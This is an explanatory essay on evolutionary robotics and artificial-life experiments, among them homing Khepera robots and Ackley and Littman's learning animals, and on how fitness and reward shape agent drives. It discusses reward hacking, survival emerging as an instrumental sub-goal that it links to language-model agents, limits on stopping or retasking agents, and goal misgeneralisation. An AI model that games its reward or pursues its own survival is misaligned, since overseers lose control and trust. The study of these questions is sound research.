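# What artificial life and evolutionary robotics learned about shaping agent drives

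## Drives, rewards and fitness: the background

Artificial life is the study of life through artificial systems, chiefly computer simulations and robots. In the related field of evolutionary robotics, researchers breed a robot's control system over many generations of selection and random variation instead of programming it by hand, as engineers normally would. Since the early 1990s, researchers in both fields have evolved simulated animals and robots, or built them with needs such as hunger and thirst, and recorded which goals these agents came to pursue. (An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them.) The agents pursued some goals that the designers had in mind and others that nobody had written down. People who train language models today face a similar problem, because they choose a measure of success and then find out what behaviour it produces.

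### What an agent can be said to want

Offspring, sweetness and fruit are all reasonable answers to the question of what a fruit-eating animal wants, and each belongs to a different level of description. Natural selection favoured those of the animal's ancestors that left the most offspring. During its own life, the animal finds sweetness rewarding and learns to repeat whatever led to a sweet taste. An observer sees it climb trees and eat fruit.

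The fitness function is the measure that determines which agents leave copies in an evolutionary process. For an animal that eats fruit, this measure is its number of offspring. An agent need not sense its own fitness, and animals have no organ that measures it. The reward function provides the signal an agent learns from during its life, such as the sweetness of the fruit. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent senses to what it does, such as eating the fruit. In most of the experiments, the policy is a neural network, which is a set of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. The network takes in sensor readings and puts out motor commands, so changing the weights changes the agent's behaviour.

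Behavior, reward and fitness can stop matching when an animal's surroundings change. Suppose someone hangs wax apples in the trees. An animal with a fixed policy of biting round red things will keep biting them. An animal that learns from sweetness will give them up after a few tries, but it will also drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Only an animal that somehow tracked its own prospects of reproduction would leave the saccharin alone. Sweetness is a proxy, something an agent pursues in place of what matters because the two usually occur together.

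Real appetites are more complicated than the example. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes rats that could press a bar to send nutrients straight into their stomachs. In some studies, they learned to press only when each infusion came with a mouthful of saccharin, and the sweet taste alone was not enough. In other studies, rats worked for the infusions alone but earned only about 30% of the calories they would normally eat. The body's need and the taste therefore act together, and food that meets the need without being tasted reinforces behavior only weakly.

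Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put the relation between fitness and reward into mathematical form. An agent with reward function r lives for some time in an environment drawn from a given range of environments. Its life leaves a history h, the full record of what it met and did, and a fitness function F turns that history into a single number, F(h). The optimal reward function r* is the one that gives the highest fitness on average:

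r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h) over the range of environments

This definition doesn't require r to resemble F. Sweetness can be an excellent reward for an animal selected for offspring, provided that sweet things mostly nourished its ancestors where they lived. But the average covers only a particular range of environments, and such a reward can be fragile outside it. In a sweetshop, for example, the same reward function has quite different effects on health and offspring.

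Singh and colleagues add that even an animal's rewards arise inside the animal. Fruit supplies sugar, and the animal's nervous system turns the taste into a reward. A drive, in a sense broad enough for both animals and machines, is an internal variable or reward term that pushes an agent towards some kinds of behaviour, with hunger as the standard example.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

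A genetic algorithm is a search method that repeatedly copies the better candidates and mutates or recombines the copies. In *Learning and Evolution*, Nolfi and Floreano (1999) describe a small one from a 1994 experiment in which simulated animals search a grid for food. Each generation has 100 animals, and each animal inherits the list of weights for its neural network.

1. Every animal lives out its life on the grid. When it steps on a cell that holds food, it eats the food.
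2. The program counts the food each animal ate. That total is its fitness.
3. The program ranks all 100 animals and keeps the best 20.
4. Each of the 20 leaves five copies of the weights it was born with, which makes 100 again.
5. In each copy the program picks five weights at random and adds a random amount to each.

The new animals then begin their lives, and the cycle repeats. The procedure uses very little information. If one animal ate twelve pieces of food and another eleven, the program ranks the first higher, but it doesn't record which wrong turn made the second miss a twelfth piece. The mutations are random, so most of them probably do harm or have no effect, and the next ranking removes the worst.

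The same method works on physical machines. Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, evolved 80 sets of weights for Khepera, a wheeled robot 55 millimetres across, in a maze shaped like a loop. Each set of weights controlled the robot for about 24 seconds, and a whole generation took about 40 minutes. At every reading of the sensors the robot scored

Φ = V (1 − √Δv) (1 − i)

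where V is the average speed of the two wheels, Δv the difference between their speeds, and i the activity of whichever infrared sensor is closest to an object. The robot therefore scores well by going fast, going straight and keeping away from walls. The formula contains no instruction about how to take a corner, and a perfect score of 1.0 is possible only in open space. Both the average and the best score rose steadily over the first 100 generations. Floreano and Mondada point out that the feedback can be sparser still: it is enough to know whether a robot reached its target.

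### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning happens within a single life. In the version that Singh and colleagues used, called Q-learning, the agent keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect from now on if it takes action a in situation s, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones. At each step the agent notes its situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Now and then it takes a random action, which lets it stumble on things it has never tried. The world moves to a new situation s′, the reward function delivers a reward r, and the agent revises one entry of the table:

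new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × highest Q available in s′]

The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The discount factor γ, 0.99 in these experiments, makes later reward worth slightly less than immediate reward.

Suppose the fruit-eating animal starts with every estimate at zero, a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99. It bites a fruit, and the sweetness is worth 1, so its estimate for biting fruit rises to 0.1. Later it climbs from the trunk to a branch where fruit hangs. Climbing brings no sweetness, but the branch now offers an action with an estimate of 0.1, so the estimate for climbing rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01. After many repetitions, value has spread backwards from the taste to the bite, the climb and the walk to the tree. The sight of fruit has become rewarding in its own right. Psychologists call this a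 secondary reward, as opposed to the primary rewards that evolution wired in.

Q-learning uses a situation, an action and a reward at every step, so it can credit or blame a single move. Evolution gets one value per life, as Nolfi and Floreano emphasise, while a living animal receives constant sensory feedback. That feedback shows only very indirectly how well the animal is doing. An inherited reward function marks parts of it as good or bad, which has to happen before learning can start. The number of offspring never enters the animal's table of learned values.

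### Gradient-based training, and evolution and learning together

Gradient-based training adjusts a network's weights in small steps computed from its errors or rewards. For each weight, the algorithm calculates how a slight increase would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights together to reduce it. A language model first learns this way to predict the next piece of a text, and later training often adjusts the same weights using rewards for whole answers. Researchers disagree about how closely this resembles evolution. One difference is that mutations occur without regard to whether they help, and selection acts on them afterwards, whereas a gradient step follows a calculated direction. Calculating that direction requires more information, which Floreano and Mondada consider a limitation when nobody can specify the right motor command in advance.

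Evolution and gradient-based training can also work on the same network towards different ends. Nolfi and Floreano describe food-seeking animals whose networks chose each move and predicted where the nearest food would appear after that move. Back-propagation, the usual way of computing gradients in a neural network, then adjusted the weights to reduce the difference between the prediction and the sensor reading. Although selection depended only on food eaten, the animals that learned to predict also got better at finding food during their lives. Populations of learners reached higher fitness, and did so sooner, than populations without learning. The prediction and movement parts of the network shared their connections from the sensors, so a change that improved prediction also changed how the animal moved.

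Learning helped later generations even though the program discarded everything an animal had learned when it copied the weights. A model that Hinton and Nowlan published in 1987 shows one way this can happen. Their networks had 20 possible connections, and only one complete setting brought any fitness, so search by mutation alone would have to hit one combination in about a million. They then let some genes leave a connection open, so that an individual could try settings at random during its life. An individual born with most connections right could find the rest, and the fewer it had left open, the sooner it found them and the more fitness it gained. Selection therefore favoured individuals with more of the right settings at birth. Descendants began to inherit settings that their ancestors had to learn, although no learned change ever passed into the genes. This pattern is known as the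 Baldwin effect. Nolfi and Floreano note that the model is a favourable case, because learning and evolution search for the same settings in an unchanging world.

### Origins

Machines with something like drives were built before the computers that could simulate them. In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, four linked electrical units with a pivoted magnet on each. When a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch stepped that unit through random settings until the magnets came to rest. The machine had no model of what had disturbed it. It showed a crude form of homeostasis, which means keeping internal variables close to preferred values, or set points.

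By December 1949 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter was showing reporters two wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, that he called tortoises. Walter's *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (1953) listed their working parts as two receptors, two nerve cells and two effectors. A tortoise drove towards moderate light and swerved away from bright light. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* explains how this circuit produced something close to hunger, though no part of the machine represented hunger. As the battery ran down, the amplifiers weakened, and the lamp in the tortoise's hutch no longer registered as too bright. The tortoise then drove up to the lamp and into its charger, and once it had recharged, the same lamp repelled it. Holland found no record that the full cycle ever quite worked. The lamp eventually set fire to the hutch, and the replacement hutch was never fitted with a charger.

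According to Berridge, drive and drive reduction dominated theories of motivation from 1900 to the 1970s. In these theories, hunger was an unpleasant state that drove the animal to act, and relief was the reward. Clark Hull proposed a single general drive fed by every need. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, recall that thirst could maintain a response learned under hunger, as Hull's theory predicted, but only to a point. In the study of animal behaviour, Konrad Lorenz proposed a hydraulic model of drive and Nikolaas Tinbergen a hierarchical one. *On the Abilities of Unconscious Freudian Motivational Drives to Evoke Conscious Emotions* groups both with Hull's as classic theories. Drive reduction lost ground partly because rats worked to switch on electrodes in their brains that also made them start eating. If hunger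 were simply unpleasant, they should have avoided the stimulation. Most theorists came to hold that a need makes food or water more attractive.

Artificial life took shape as a field after a workshop that Chris Langton organised in September 1987. Dorin and Stepney (2024) recount in *What Is Artificial Life Today, and Where Should It Go?* that he defined its subject as "life as it could be". The idea of treating a robot's control system as a chromosome dates from the same few years. Floreano and Mondada credit Dave Cliff, Inman Harvey and Phil Husbands of the University of Sussex with coining the name "evolutionary robotics" in 1993.

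### Four questions for the experiments

The experiments that followed bear on four questions. One is which goals emerge. An emergent goal is a state that an agent reliably works towards although no fitness or reward term specifies it, and it is hard to distinguish from a habit that looks like a goal. Another is how drives conflict. An animal that is both hungry and thirsty cannot walk to the food and the water at once, and deciding which need governs its behaviour now is called the problem of action selection.

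Agents can also exploit their scores through reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated measure in a way that defeats its purpose. Evolution can produce this as easily as learning can. The remaining question is how well designers can still direct, restrict, retask or stop an agent, or a whole population, once selection or learning has begun to shape what it does.

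## The robot that learned to recharge without being told to

The formula that scored robots in the looped maze took several attempts to get right. Mondada and Floreano, in *Evolution of neural control structures*, describe an early version that had no term for driving straight:

Φ = V (1 − i)

As before, V measures speed and i rises near walls. Robots that evolved under this formula drove in circles a little smaller than the widest open space in the maze. Their wheels turned fast and they hit nothing, so they scored well while staying in one part of the maze. Mondada and Floreano added the term for straight driving to stop the circling.

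For their next experiment, Floreano and Mondada went back to the short formula and changed the robot and its surroundings instead. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), they gave the robot a battery that ran down and put a charger in one corner of an arena. The formula still had no term for batteries or chargers, and a robot could still get a reasonable score by spinning on open floor. After 240 generations, though, the best robot drove around the arena at nearly full speed, went to the charger shortly before its battery ran out, and left immediately.

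### The robot and its arena

The robot was the same small Khepera. Eight infrared sensors detected walls up to about 5 centimetres away, and two of them also measured the surrounding light. A sensor under the body detected black floor, and a gauge measured the battery's charge. These 12 inputs fed five hidden units, which drove two outputs that set the wheel speeds. The hidden units were recurrent, meaning that each also received the activity of all five from the previous step. This gave the network a short memory, so the same sensor readings could lead to different movements depending on what the robot had just been doing. The genetic algorithm evolved all 102 weights and thresholds, which stayed fixed during a robot's life.

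The arena measured 40 by 45 centimetres and stood in a dark room, lit only by a tower of small lamps in one corner. Black paint on the floor under the tower, out to about 8 centimetres, marked the charger. A full charge of the simulated battery lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and reaching the black floor restored it instantly. The experiment took ten days. With Khepera's real battery, which runs for 40 minutes and needs another 30 to recharge, it would have taken about six years.

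Each generation consisted of 100 networks, which controlled the same robot one at a time. Every network started with a full battery. At each step the program added Φ to the network's total, except on the black floor, where it added nothing. A life ended when the battery ran out or after 150 steps, whichever came first. The program then divided the total by 150 to get the network's fitness.

### Why recharging paid

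Because the program added up the score over a robot's whole life, a robot that lived longer had more steps in which to score points. A robot that averages 0.6 points per step while driving collects 30 points if it dies at step 50. If it lives for all 150 steps and spends almost no time charging, it collects about 90. The table compares a few such cases.

| What the robot does | Steps that score | Average per step | Fitness |
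|---|---|---|---|
| Drives well, never recharges | 50 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Drives perfectly, never recharges | 50 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Drives at half the quality, recharges | 135 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Drives well, recharges, spends 15 steps on the charger | 135 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Parks on the charger | close to 0 | – | close to 0 |

No robot could score above a third of the maximum without recharging, however well it drove. A robot that crossed the black floor by chance at step 30 recharged its battery and ran until step 80, so it scored about 60% more than an equally good driver that missed the corner. Selection could therefore favour robots that reached the charger by accident long before any robot steered towards it.

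Floreano and Mondada describe recharging as a sub-goal that the robot created for itself to serve a more general one. That is fair if we consider only the scoring formula. But the designers had made the robot's lifespan depend on its battery, marked the charger with a lamp and black paint, and given the network sensors for the light, the floor and the charge. Anyone who did the calculations in advance could have predicted that recharging would raise the score. Surviving helped the robot score, and researchers now also look for this pattern in language-model agents.

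### What evolved

Average and best fitness both rose throughout the run. The best robots began to reach the 150-step limit after about 150 generations, and over the last 90 generations robots also spent less time on the charger. Floreano and Mondada then studied the best network of the final generation much as a biologist would study an animal, fitting the robot with a laser-tracking helmet and recording its position, its battery level and the activity of every hidden unit.

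When the robot started at the charger, it left at once and returned only when about a tenth of its charge remained, enough for roughly five more steps. It spent about 90% of its time away from the charger. Floreano's later paper, *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, puts the charge on arrival at about 2%, enough for a single step.

To check that the battery level caused these returns, Floreano and Mondada started the robot from four places at equal distances from the charger. The robot avoided the black floor when its battery was full, but drove straight there from all four places when it had six steps of charge left.

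One of the five hidden units seemed to control the switch. Its activity stayed low while the battery was well charged, apart from brief changes after turns. Once the charge became critically low, its activity rose until the robot reached the charger. Its activity also varied with the robot's position and heading, forming a rough map of the arena. Floreano and Mondada compare this to the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot, though they stress that the similarity is only functional.

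A repeat run from different random weights reached similar performance in 150 generations. But the robot had clear limits. It missed the charger when it started from a standstill at certain positions and angles, mostly by a few millimetres and at worst by 3 centimetres. It could reach the charger from the same places if it was already moving. Obstacles were a bigger problem. When Floreano and Mondada put small round obstacles in the arena from the start, the robots never learned to recharge regularly. When they added the obstacles only after homing had evolved, the robots could find the charger from only a few starting points, even after almost 1,000 hours of further evolution. They doubted how well the method would scale to harsher surroundings.

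### A goal or a well-timed habit

A robot can return to its charger on time without aiming for it. In a small rectangular arena, a robot that drives straight and turns at every wall may cross the charging corner every 40 steps or so just because of the arena's shape. Researchers can tell such a habit from an emergent goal by changing something and seeing whether the behaviour adjusts.

Floreano and Mondada switched off the lamps. The robot made its usual runs and wall turns, on more curved paths, until about a third of its charge was left. For its last 18 steps it drove in a circle in the middle of the arena, which they interpret as a likely search for the light. A robot that only had a habit of turning at walls would have carried on as before. But the circle may have a simpler explanation: a low battery makes the network turn, and the light normally straightens the path once the robot faces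 it. Grey Walter's tortoises steered by light in a similarly simple way. Even if this explanation is right, the robot corrects its course towards the lit corner when its charge is low, which is enough for an emergent goal in the sense used here.

Other changes showed more exactly what the robot was working towards. When the black floor no longer recharged the battery, the robot stayed and explored it until it ran out of power. When Floreano moved the lamps to another corner and left the working charger where it was, the robot drove to the lamps and searched around them in wider loops until the battery died. Light had always marked the charger during evolution and had become a proxy for it, as sweetness is for calories.

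Seth's replication in *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity* (1998) shows how easily a habit can be mistaken for a goal. Seth evolved the same kind of network in simulation, with the same formula and a similar arena. He added a lot of random variation to the sensor readings, the robot's movements and the size of the arena in some runs, and almost none in others. Both conditions produced very fit robots, and in the normal arena their paths looked much alike.

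Seth then compared six robots from each condition. When he removed the lamp, the robots that had evolved with noise began to circle, and when he removed the black floor, they searched the corner where it had been. The robots that had evolved without noise did neither. They had evolved only to drive straight and turn at walls, a routine that happened to take them over the charger often enough. Without walls, the one he tested reached the charger just once in a series of trials, and its hidden units hardly responded. Only the robots that had evolved with noise also worked when Seth loaded their networks into real Kheperas.

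A robot that looked for its charger and a robot that only ran into it thus had the same fitness formula and the same fitness. They behaved differently because they had evolved in different surroundings. Turning at the walls was enough when the walls were always in the same place, but a robot had to use the light and its battery gauge when distances and readings kept varying. In *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, Seth later defended the more general idea that complex behaviour is a way of responding well to a variable environment. A fitness function on its own is therefore a poor guide to which goals will emerge, and so is a high score in the original conditions.

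### Moving the lamp for good

A single robot could not adapt to the moved lamp because its weights were fixed, but the population could evolve to do so. Floreano took the networks of generation 240, put the lamp in each of the other three corners in turn, and let evolution continue for 80 more generations each time. In the two slowest cases, a robot as good as the old champion appeared within 20 generations, less than a tenth of the original training time.

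Recovery was fastest with the lamp diagonally opposite the charger. Floreano's explanation is that changing a few weights could reverse the network's internal map, whereas the other lamp positions required rotating it. More generally, the population still contained networks that had been mediocre under the old arrangement but happened to suit the new one.

Floreano then took one of the re-adapted populations and returned the lamp to its first position. The best robots coped almost immediately, so some of the population had kept the earlier skill. But average fitness did not rise over the next 30 generations. Floreano suspected that the earlier retraining had used up much of the variety that selection needs, which would make each further change of task harder to adapt to.

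### Copying whatever survives

Floreano and Mondada suggested repeating the experiment without a fitness function and copying the robots that lived longest. In their arena, this would probably have produced robots that stayed on the charger. The original fitness function gave robots no points for time spent there, but without it, the robots that never left would outlive all the others. Selecting for survival produces interesting behaviour only in environments where survival requires it.

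Lifespan can also serve as the fitness function itself. *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* (2026) scores agents by the share of each trial they survive. Over 20 trials, the worst result counts for 90% of fitness and the average for the other 10%. Of more than 2,000 evolutionary runs, only about 5% produced an agent that survived every trial to the end, so evolution usually falls a little short of full survival even when the score measures survival directly.

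*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) drops the ranking. "Non-episodic" means that nobody resets the world between generations. Up to 1,000 agents live on a grid of 200 by 400 cells and look for food. An agent starts with 3 units of energy, loses 0.025 at every step and gains 1 whenever it eats. If it keeps its energy above a threshold for long enough, a copy with slightly altered weights appears beside it. It dies if its energy stays too low for too long or if it grows too old. Groups of robots can evolve in a similar way, with controllers spreading from robot to robot and no central program to compare them.

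Food in this world grows mostly next to other food, so agents that strip a patch bare destroy their own supply. Two feeding strategies emerged and coexisted. Some agents travelled in nearly straight lines and ate whatever they came across, while others stayed beside a patch, ate occasionally, and let it spread. Hamon and colleagues then moved 50 evolved agents into small test worlds, much as Floreano and Mondada had manipulated their arena. Nine of the 50 adjusted to the supply, eating less readily where food was plentiful and more readily where it was scarce. When agents could reproduce in these tests, consumption rose as newcomers appeared and then slowed again.

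No score rewarded this restraint, but it benefited agents because they and their offspring lived off the same patch. Such a link between neighbours can support other behaviour too. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024) reports that agents in a similar world evolved to feed their own young, and that they became more selective about whom they fed as feeding became more common. The evidence for restraint is more limited, because three of the five runs by Hamon and colleagues collapsed and their detailed results come from a single run.

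In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to populations of more than 60,000 agents. The agents need water, energy and biomass, a material that each must collect before it can reproduce. On a map with sea on one side and a beach on the other, agents that wandered inland often failed to find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on the sand. In one run without a compass sense, this drained the sea of biomass until the last agent died at around step 185,000. In a comparable run with a compass, some agents began to walk inland, collect the biomass and return to the water. They had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population lasted for the full two million steps.

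The trips to water resemble Khepera's trips to its charger, and they depended just as much on the surroundings. When agents had a compass, the trips evolved in every run on maps of 256 by 256 cells or larger, while populations on smaller maps were more likely to die out first. The trips also evolved in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, where walking due east or west always leads to water. Around a lake, where no fixed direction always leads to water, they evolved in only two of four runs, and the other two populations died out. These agents have no memory, so a simple link between thirst and a compass direction may explain much of the behaviour. Bejjani and colleagues detected the trips from a fall of at least 10% in the biomass on land, which is stronger evidence of what the population did than of any one agent's goal.

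How completely such systems remove the score is debatable. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, started with a score for gathering energy and faded it out over 2,000 generations. In 7 of 12 runs evolution stayed active afterwards, meaning that at least a tenth of genetic changes lasted more than 500 generations, but the complexity of behaviour levelled off in all seven. A companion paper, Sharma's *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026), lists what went wrong in the failed runs, including takeovers by a single lineage and aimless drift. The successful runs depended on two regulators. One adjusted the harshness of the world to keep 70–90% of agents viable, and the other brought back archived genomes when variety fell. Without either one, more than 90% of runs failed. The program also still chose survivors by comparing them on measures such as energy efficiency, so some of the designer's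 preferences remained.

Even without any such comparison, a designer's preferences can enter through the rules of the world. In *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), simulated cells die when their hunger reaches 150 or their energy reaches zero. Isolation makes a cell hungrier, while a cell with eight chemically similar neighbours gains 0.5 units of energy and loses 5 points of hunger. No fitness term includes clustering, but these rules favour it about as directly as a reward would.

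## Simulated animals that inherit their sense of good and bad

The robots that found their charger could not learn from experience, because their weights stayed fixed for life. An animal that learns needs some signal that things are getting better or worse, and if no program scores its behavior, that signal has to come from inside the animal. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991) describes simulated animals of this kind, which David Ackley and Michael Littman built at Bellcore, an American telephone research laboratory. Each animal inherits a fixed sense of good and bad and learns from it. Natural selection is the only outside feedback. Ackley told Kevin Kelly, who recounts the work in *Out of Control*, that death was the least informative teacher he could find.

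### A world with no score

The animals live on a grid with plants, carnivores, walls, and trees that give shelter. They get energy by eating and die if they run out or if a carnivore kills them. An animal with enough energy reproduces by copying its genes, with occasional mutations, and two animals close together can also produce offspring with a mixture of their genes. No program ranks the animals. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, call this kind of fitness endogenous because it results from everything that happens to an animal during its life.

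The 1991 paper left out many of the settings, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) chose their own values when they rebuilt the world for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. Their grid measures 100 by 100 cells. Eating a plant refills an animal's energy store, a step uses 0.3% of it, and reproducing uses half. Carnivores can see six cells away, and the animals only four. An animal in a tree is invisible to carnivores but cannot move until it climbs down.

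Every animal has two neural networks. The evaluation network turns what the animal senses into a single number that rates its situation, and its weights never change. The action network turns the same information into a move to one of the four neighbouring cells, and its weights change as the animal learns. Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, counts 84 inherited weights, each stored as four bits. The reconstruction also has 84 weights. Its 28 inputs give 28 weights for the evaluation network's one output and 56 for the action network's two.

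The animal learns from changes in its own rating E:

r = E(now) − E(one step ago)

If r is positive, the animal becomes more likely to repeat its last move in a similar situation, and if r is negative, less likely. In the reconstruction, a plant three cells to the north gives an input of about 0.67, which rises to about 0.83 when the animal steps towards it. With an inherited weight of 0.6 on this input, the step adds about 0.1 to the sum that determines the rating, so the animal learns to approach plants. With a weight of −0.6, the same step lowers the rating and the animal learns to avoid them. Nothing corrects this animal during its life, so it will probably starve and its genes will disappear.

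An animal that rated its situation only by nearby food would learn to stop one cell short of a meal, because a plant adds nothing to the rating once the animal eats it. To learn to eat, the animal also needs a positive weight on its own energy, large enough to make up for the loss of the plant.

### Learning, evolution, both or neither

Ackley and Littman compared populations that could both learn and evolve with populations that could only learn or only evolve. They also tested animals with fixed random weights and animals that wandered at random. They measured how long each population lasted before it died out, averaged over many runs. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, according to Mitchell and Forrest. Learning alone came close behind, and evolution alone did far worse.

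Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo found the same order in 4,000 trials of each kind, which they stopped after 2,000 steps.

| Population | Average survival in steps | Trials with survivors at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 9% |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 3% |
| Random walk | 864 | 3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2% |

Evolution alone did slightly worse than wandering at random. One likely reason is that a good goal takes fewer genes to encode than good behaviour. The evaluation network needs four positive weights to rate plants as good in all four directions, while the action network needs eight weights in the right pattern to walk towards them, because two outputs together encode each move. Evolution can therefore find a useful goal sooner than useful behaviour, and the animal can learn the behaviour.

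The results support this explanation only in part. Selection had never shaped the evaluation networks in the learning-only populations, yet those populations lasted nearly as long. Inherited improvements added only about 6% to average survival. But a whole trial in the reconstruction was 2,000 steps, which is a short time for evolution. Kelly reports that successful individuals in the original world lived for 25,000 steps.

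When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of if-then rules, populations with both evolution and learning again lasted longest, averaging 1,277 steps. Those with learning alone averaged 1,149 steps, and those with evolution alone averaged 1,013, well above the random walk. The very poor result for evolution alone with the networks therefore seems to depend partly on how the designers built the animals.

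### How learned behaviour becomes inborn

Ackley and Littman then ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit. It survived for a long time but eventually died out. They explained what happened to the population using the Baldwin effect, which biologists had discussed since the 1890s, and a new mechanism they called shielding.

In the Baldwin effect, inborn behaviour gradually replaces learned behaviour, as it did in Hinton and Nowlan's networks. In Mitchell's example, animals that can learn to avoid a poisonous plant survive more often. This allows more time for a mutation to produce a descendant that avoids the plant from birth and so never risks a fatal mistake while learning.

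To look for this effect, Ackley and Littman compared how much different genes varied across the population. Mutation alters all genes, but selection removes harmful changes, so genes that matter more for survival vary less. Early on, the genes that rated nearby food as good varied little, while those for the initial tendency to approach food varied more. Later the pattern reversed. Animals at first needed the right rating to learn to approach food, but the rating mattered less once they approached it from birth.

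How far this process goes depends on how much learning costs. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, where networks had to find one correct setting of 20 connections, an individual's fitness was

1 + 19n / 1,000

where n is the number of its 1,000 guesses still left when it found the answer. An individual born with 16 connections right and four open has 16 combinations to try. It needs about 16 guesses on average and ends up with a fitness of about 19.7, compared with 20 for one born with everything right. Selection has little reason to fix the last few connections, and many stayed open. Mitchell describes a longer replication by Richard Belew in which about 30% were still open after 500 generations.

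Biologists have also questioned how often the Baldwin effect occurs in nature. George Gaylord Simpson accepted in 1953 that it was possible but saw no evidence that it was important, because mutations don't occur in response to what an animal has learned. Conrad Waddington had proposed a similar process, genetic assimilation, and demonstrated it in fruit flies, but this doesn't show how common it is. Nolfi and Floreano recount that Giles Mayley showed in 1997 that learned traits become inborn more readily when small genetic changes and small learned changes have similar effects. Ackley and Littman's animals are therefore a favourable case, because learning and mutation change the same action weights. Mitchell and Forrest note that nobody had measured how strong the effect was in Ackley and Littman's world.

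A programmer can avoid this slow route by copying what the parents learned straight into their offspring. Ackley and Littman later tried this with about a million individuals on a parallel computer. According to Kelly, this method found solutions almost twice as good as ordinary evolution did. Nolfi and Floreano point to later work by Sasaki and Tokoro in which ordinary evolution did much better when the environment changed or when individuals had different experiences, since what was useful for a parent to learn may then be wrong for its offspring.

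### How good behaviour protects bad judgement

Shielding occurs when good inborn behaviour keeps selection from removing bad inherited judgements. Suppose the animals avoid carnivores from birth, and a mutation makes one animal's evaluation network rate nearby carnivores as good. This mutation would soon kill an animal that had to learn how to react. But an animal born avoiding carnivores can survive and reproduce, passing on both the avoidance and the bad judgement. If selection doesn't remove the mutation, it can spread by chance or alongside useful genes.

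The protection is incomplete, because the animal keeps learning. Whenever it moves away from a carnivore, its rating falls, and the learning rule makes that move less likely. Its inborn avoidance should therefore weaken with age, even if the world stays the same. Selection acts against the bad judgement only if the avoidance weakens early enough to reduce the number of offspring. An animal that rarely meets carnivores, or that reproduces young, can pass the judgement on and still have almost as many offspring.

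The Baldwin effect makes shielding more likely. As a behaviour becomes inborn, the judgement that once taught it matters less, and mutations can damage that judgement. The population may look as well adapted as ever, but if a later mutation spoils the inborn behaviour, or if conditions change, the animals must learn again from judgements that no longer favour the right behaviour. Ackley and Littman followed only one population for so long, so their account gives little idea of how often shielding leads to extinction. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's trials were too short to test this.

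Ackley also edited the genes of evolved animals by hand after noticing that they left some resources unused. The edited animals did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted that they could last more than 300 generations. Kelly calls this the first testable proof that what is best for an individual may not be best for its species. A conference talk is weak support for that claim, and Kelly doesn't report how many populations Ackley tried. One possible cause is that better foragers leave less food for others, as happened in Hamon and colleagues' world when agents stripped their patches bare. Whatever the cause, a designer who improves individual animals can still misjudge the effect on the population.

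### Learning one task while being selected for another

Ackley and Littman's animals inherited the signal they learned from. In the 1994 experiment by Stefano Nolfi, Jeffrey Elman and Domenico Parisi, food-seeking animals learned to predict where food would appear. Their sensors supplied the correct answer one step later, so the learning signal came from the world rather than from a teacher or an inherited judgement.

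Each network had two inputs for the angle and distance of the nearest food and two for the move the animal was about to make. Seven hidden units fed both the outputs for the next move and those for the prediction, so learning to predict also changed how the animal moved.

Nolfi and Floreano explain how such changes can help an animal find food. Learning moves an individual away from its starting weights, which lets evolution test other weights near them. If learning to predict makes one animal a worse forager and another a better one, the second eats more and leaves more copies of the weights it was born with. Selection can thus favour starting weights that learning to predict will improve. Prediction and foraging don't need to be similar tasks, as long as learning to predict tends to improve foraging in the animals that reproduce.

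This benefit may depend on the environment. In a follow-up, *Learning and Evolution in a Continuous Environment*, robots searched for food in an open space without a grid. Those that learned to predict their next sensor readings found food no better than those with fixed strategies. Training agents on one task therefore does not reliably improve their performance on a different task they are selected for.

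### Comparison with goal misgeneralisation

Shielded animals behave well for a while despite a bad judgement. A related problem in reinforcement learning is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022. In their best-known example, an agent learned a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level, so reaching the end was a proxy for getting the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites this work and companion experiments by Shah and colleagues as evidence that a correctly specified reward doesn't guarantee the intended goal. Floreano's robot made the same kind of mistake when it drove to the relocated lamps and searched there until its battery ran out.

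Shielding and goal misgeneralisation both occur because evolution and training correct errors only when those errors affect survival or reward. The coin game never penalised the agent for heading right, just as misjudging carnivores rarely harms animals that already behave skilfully.

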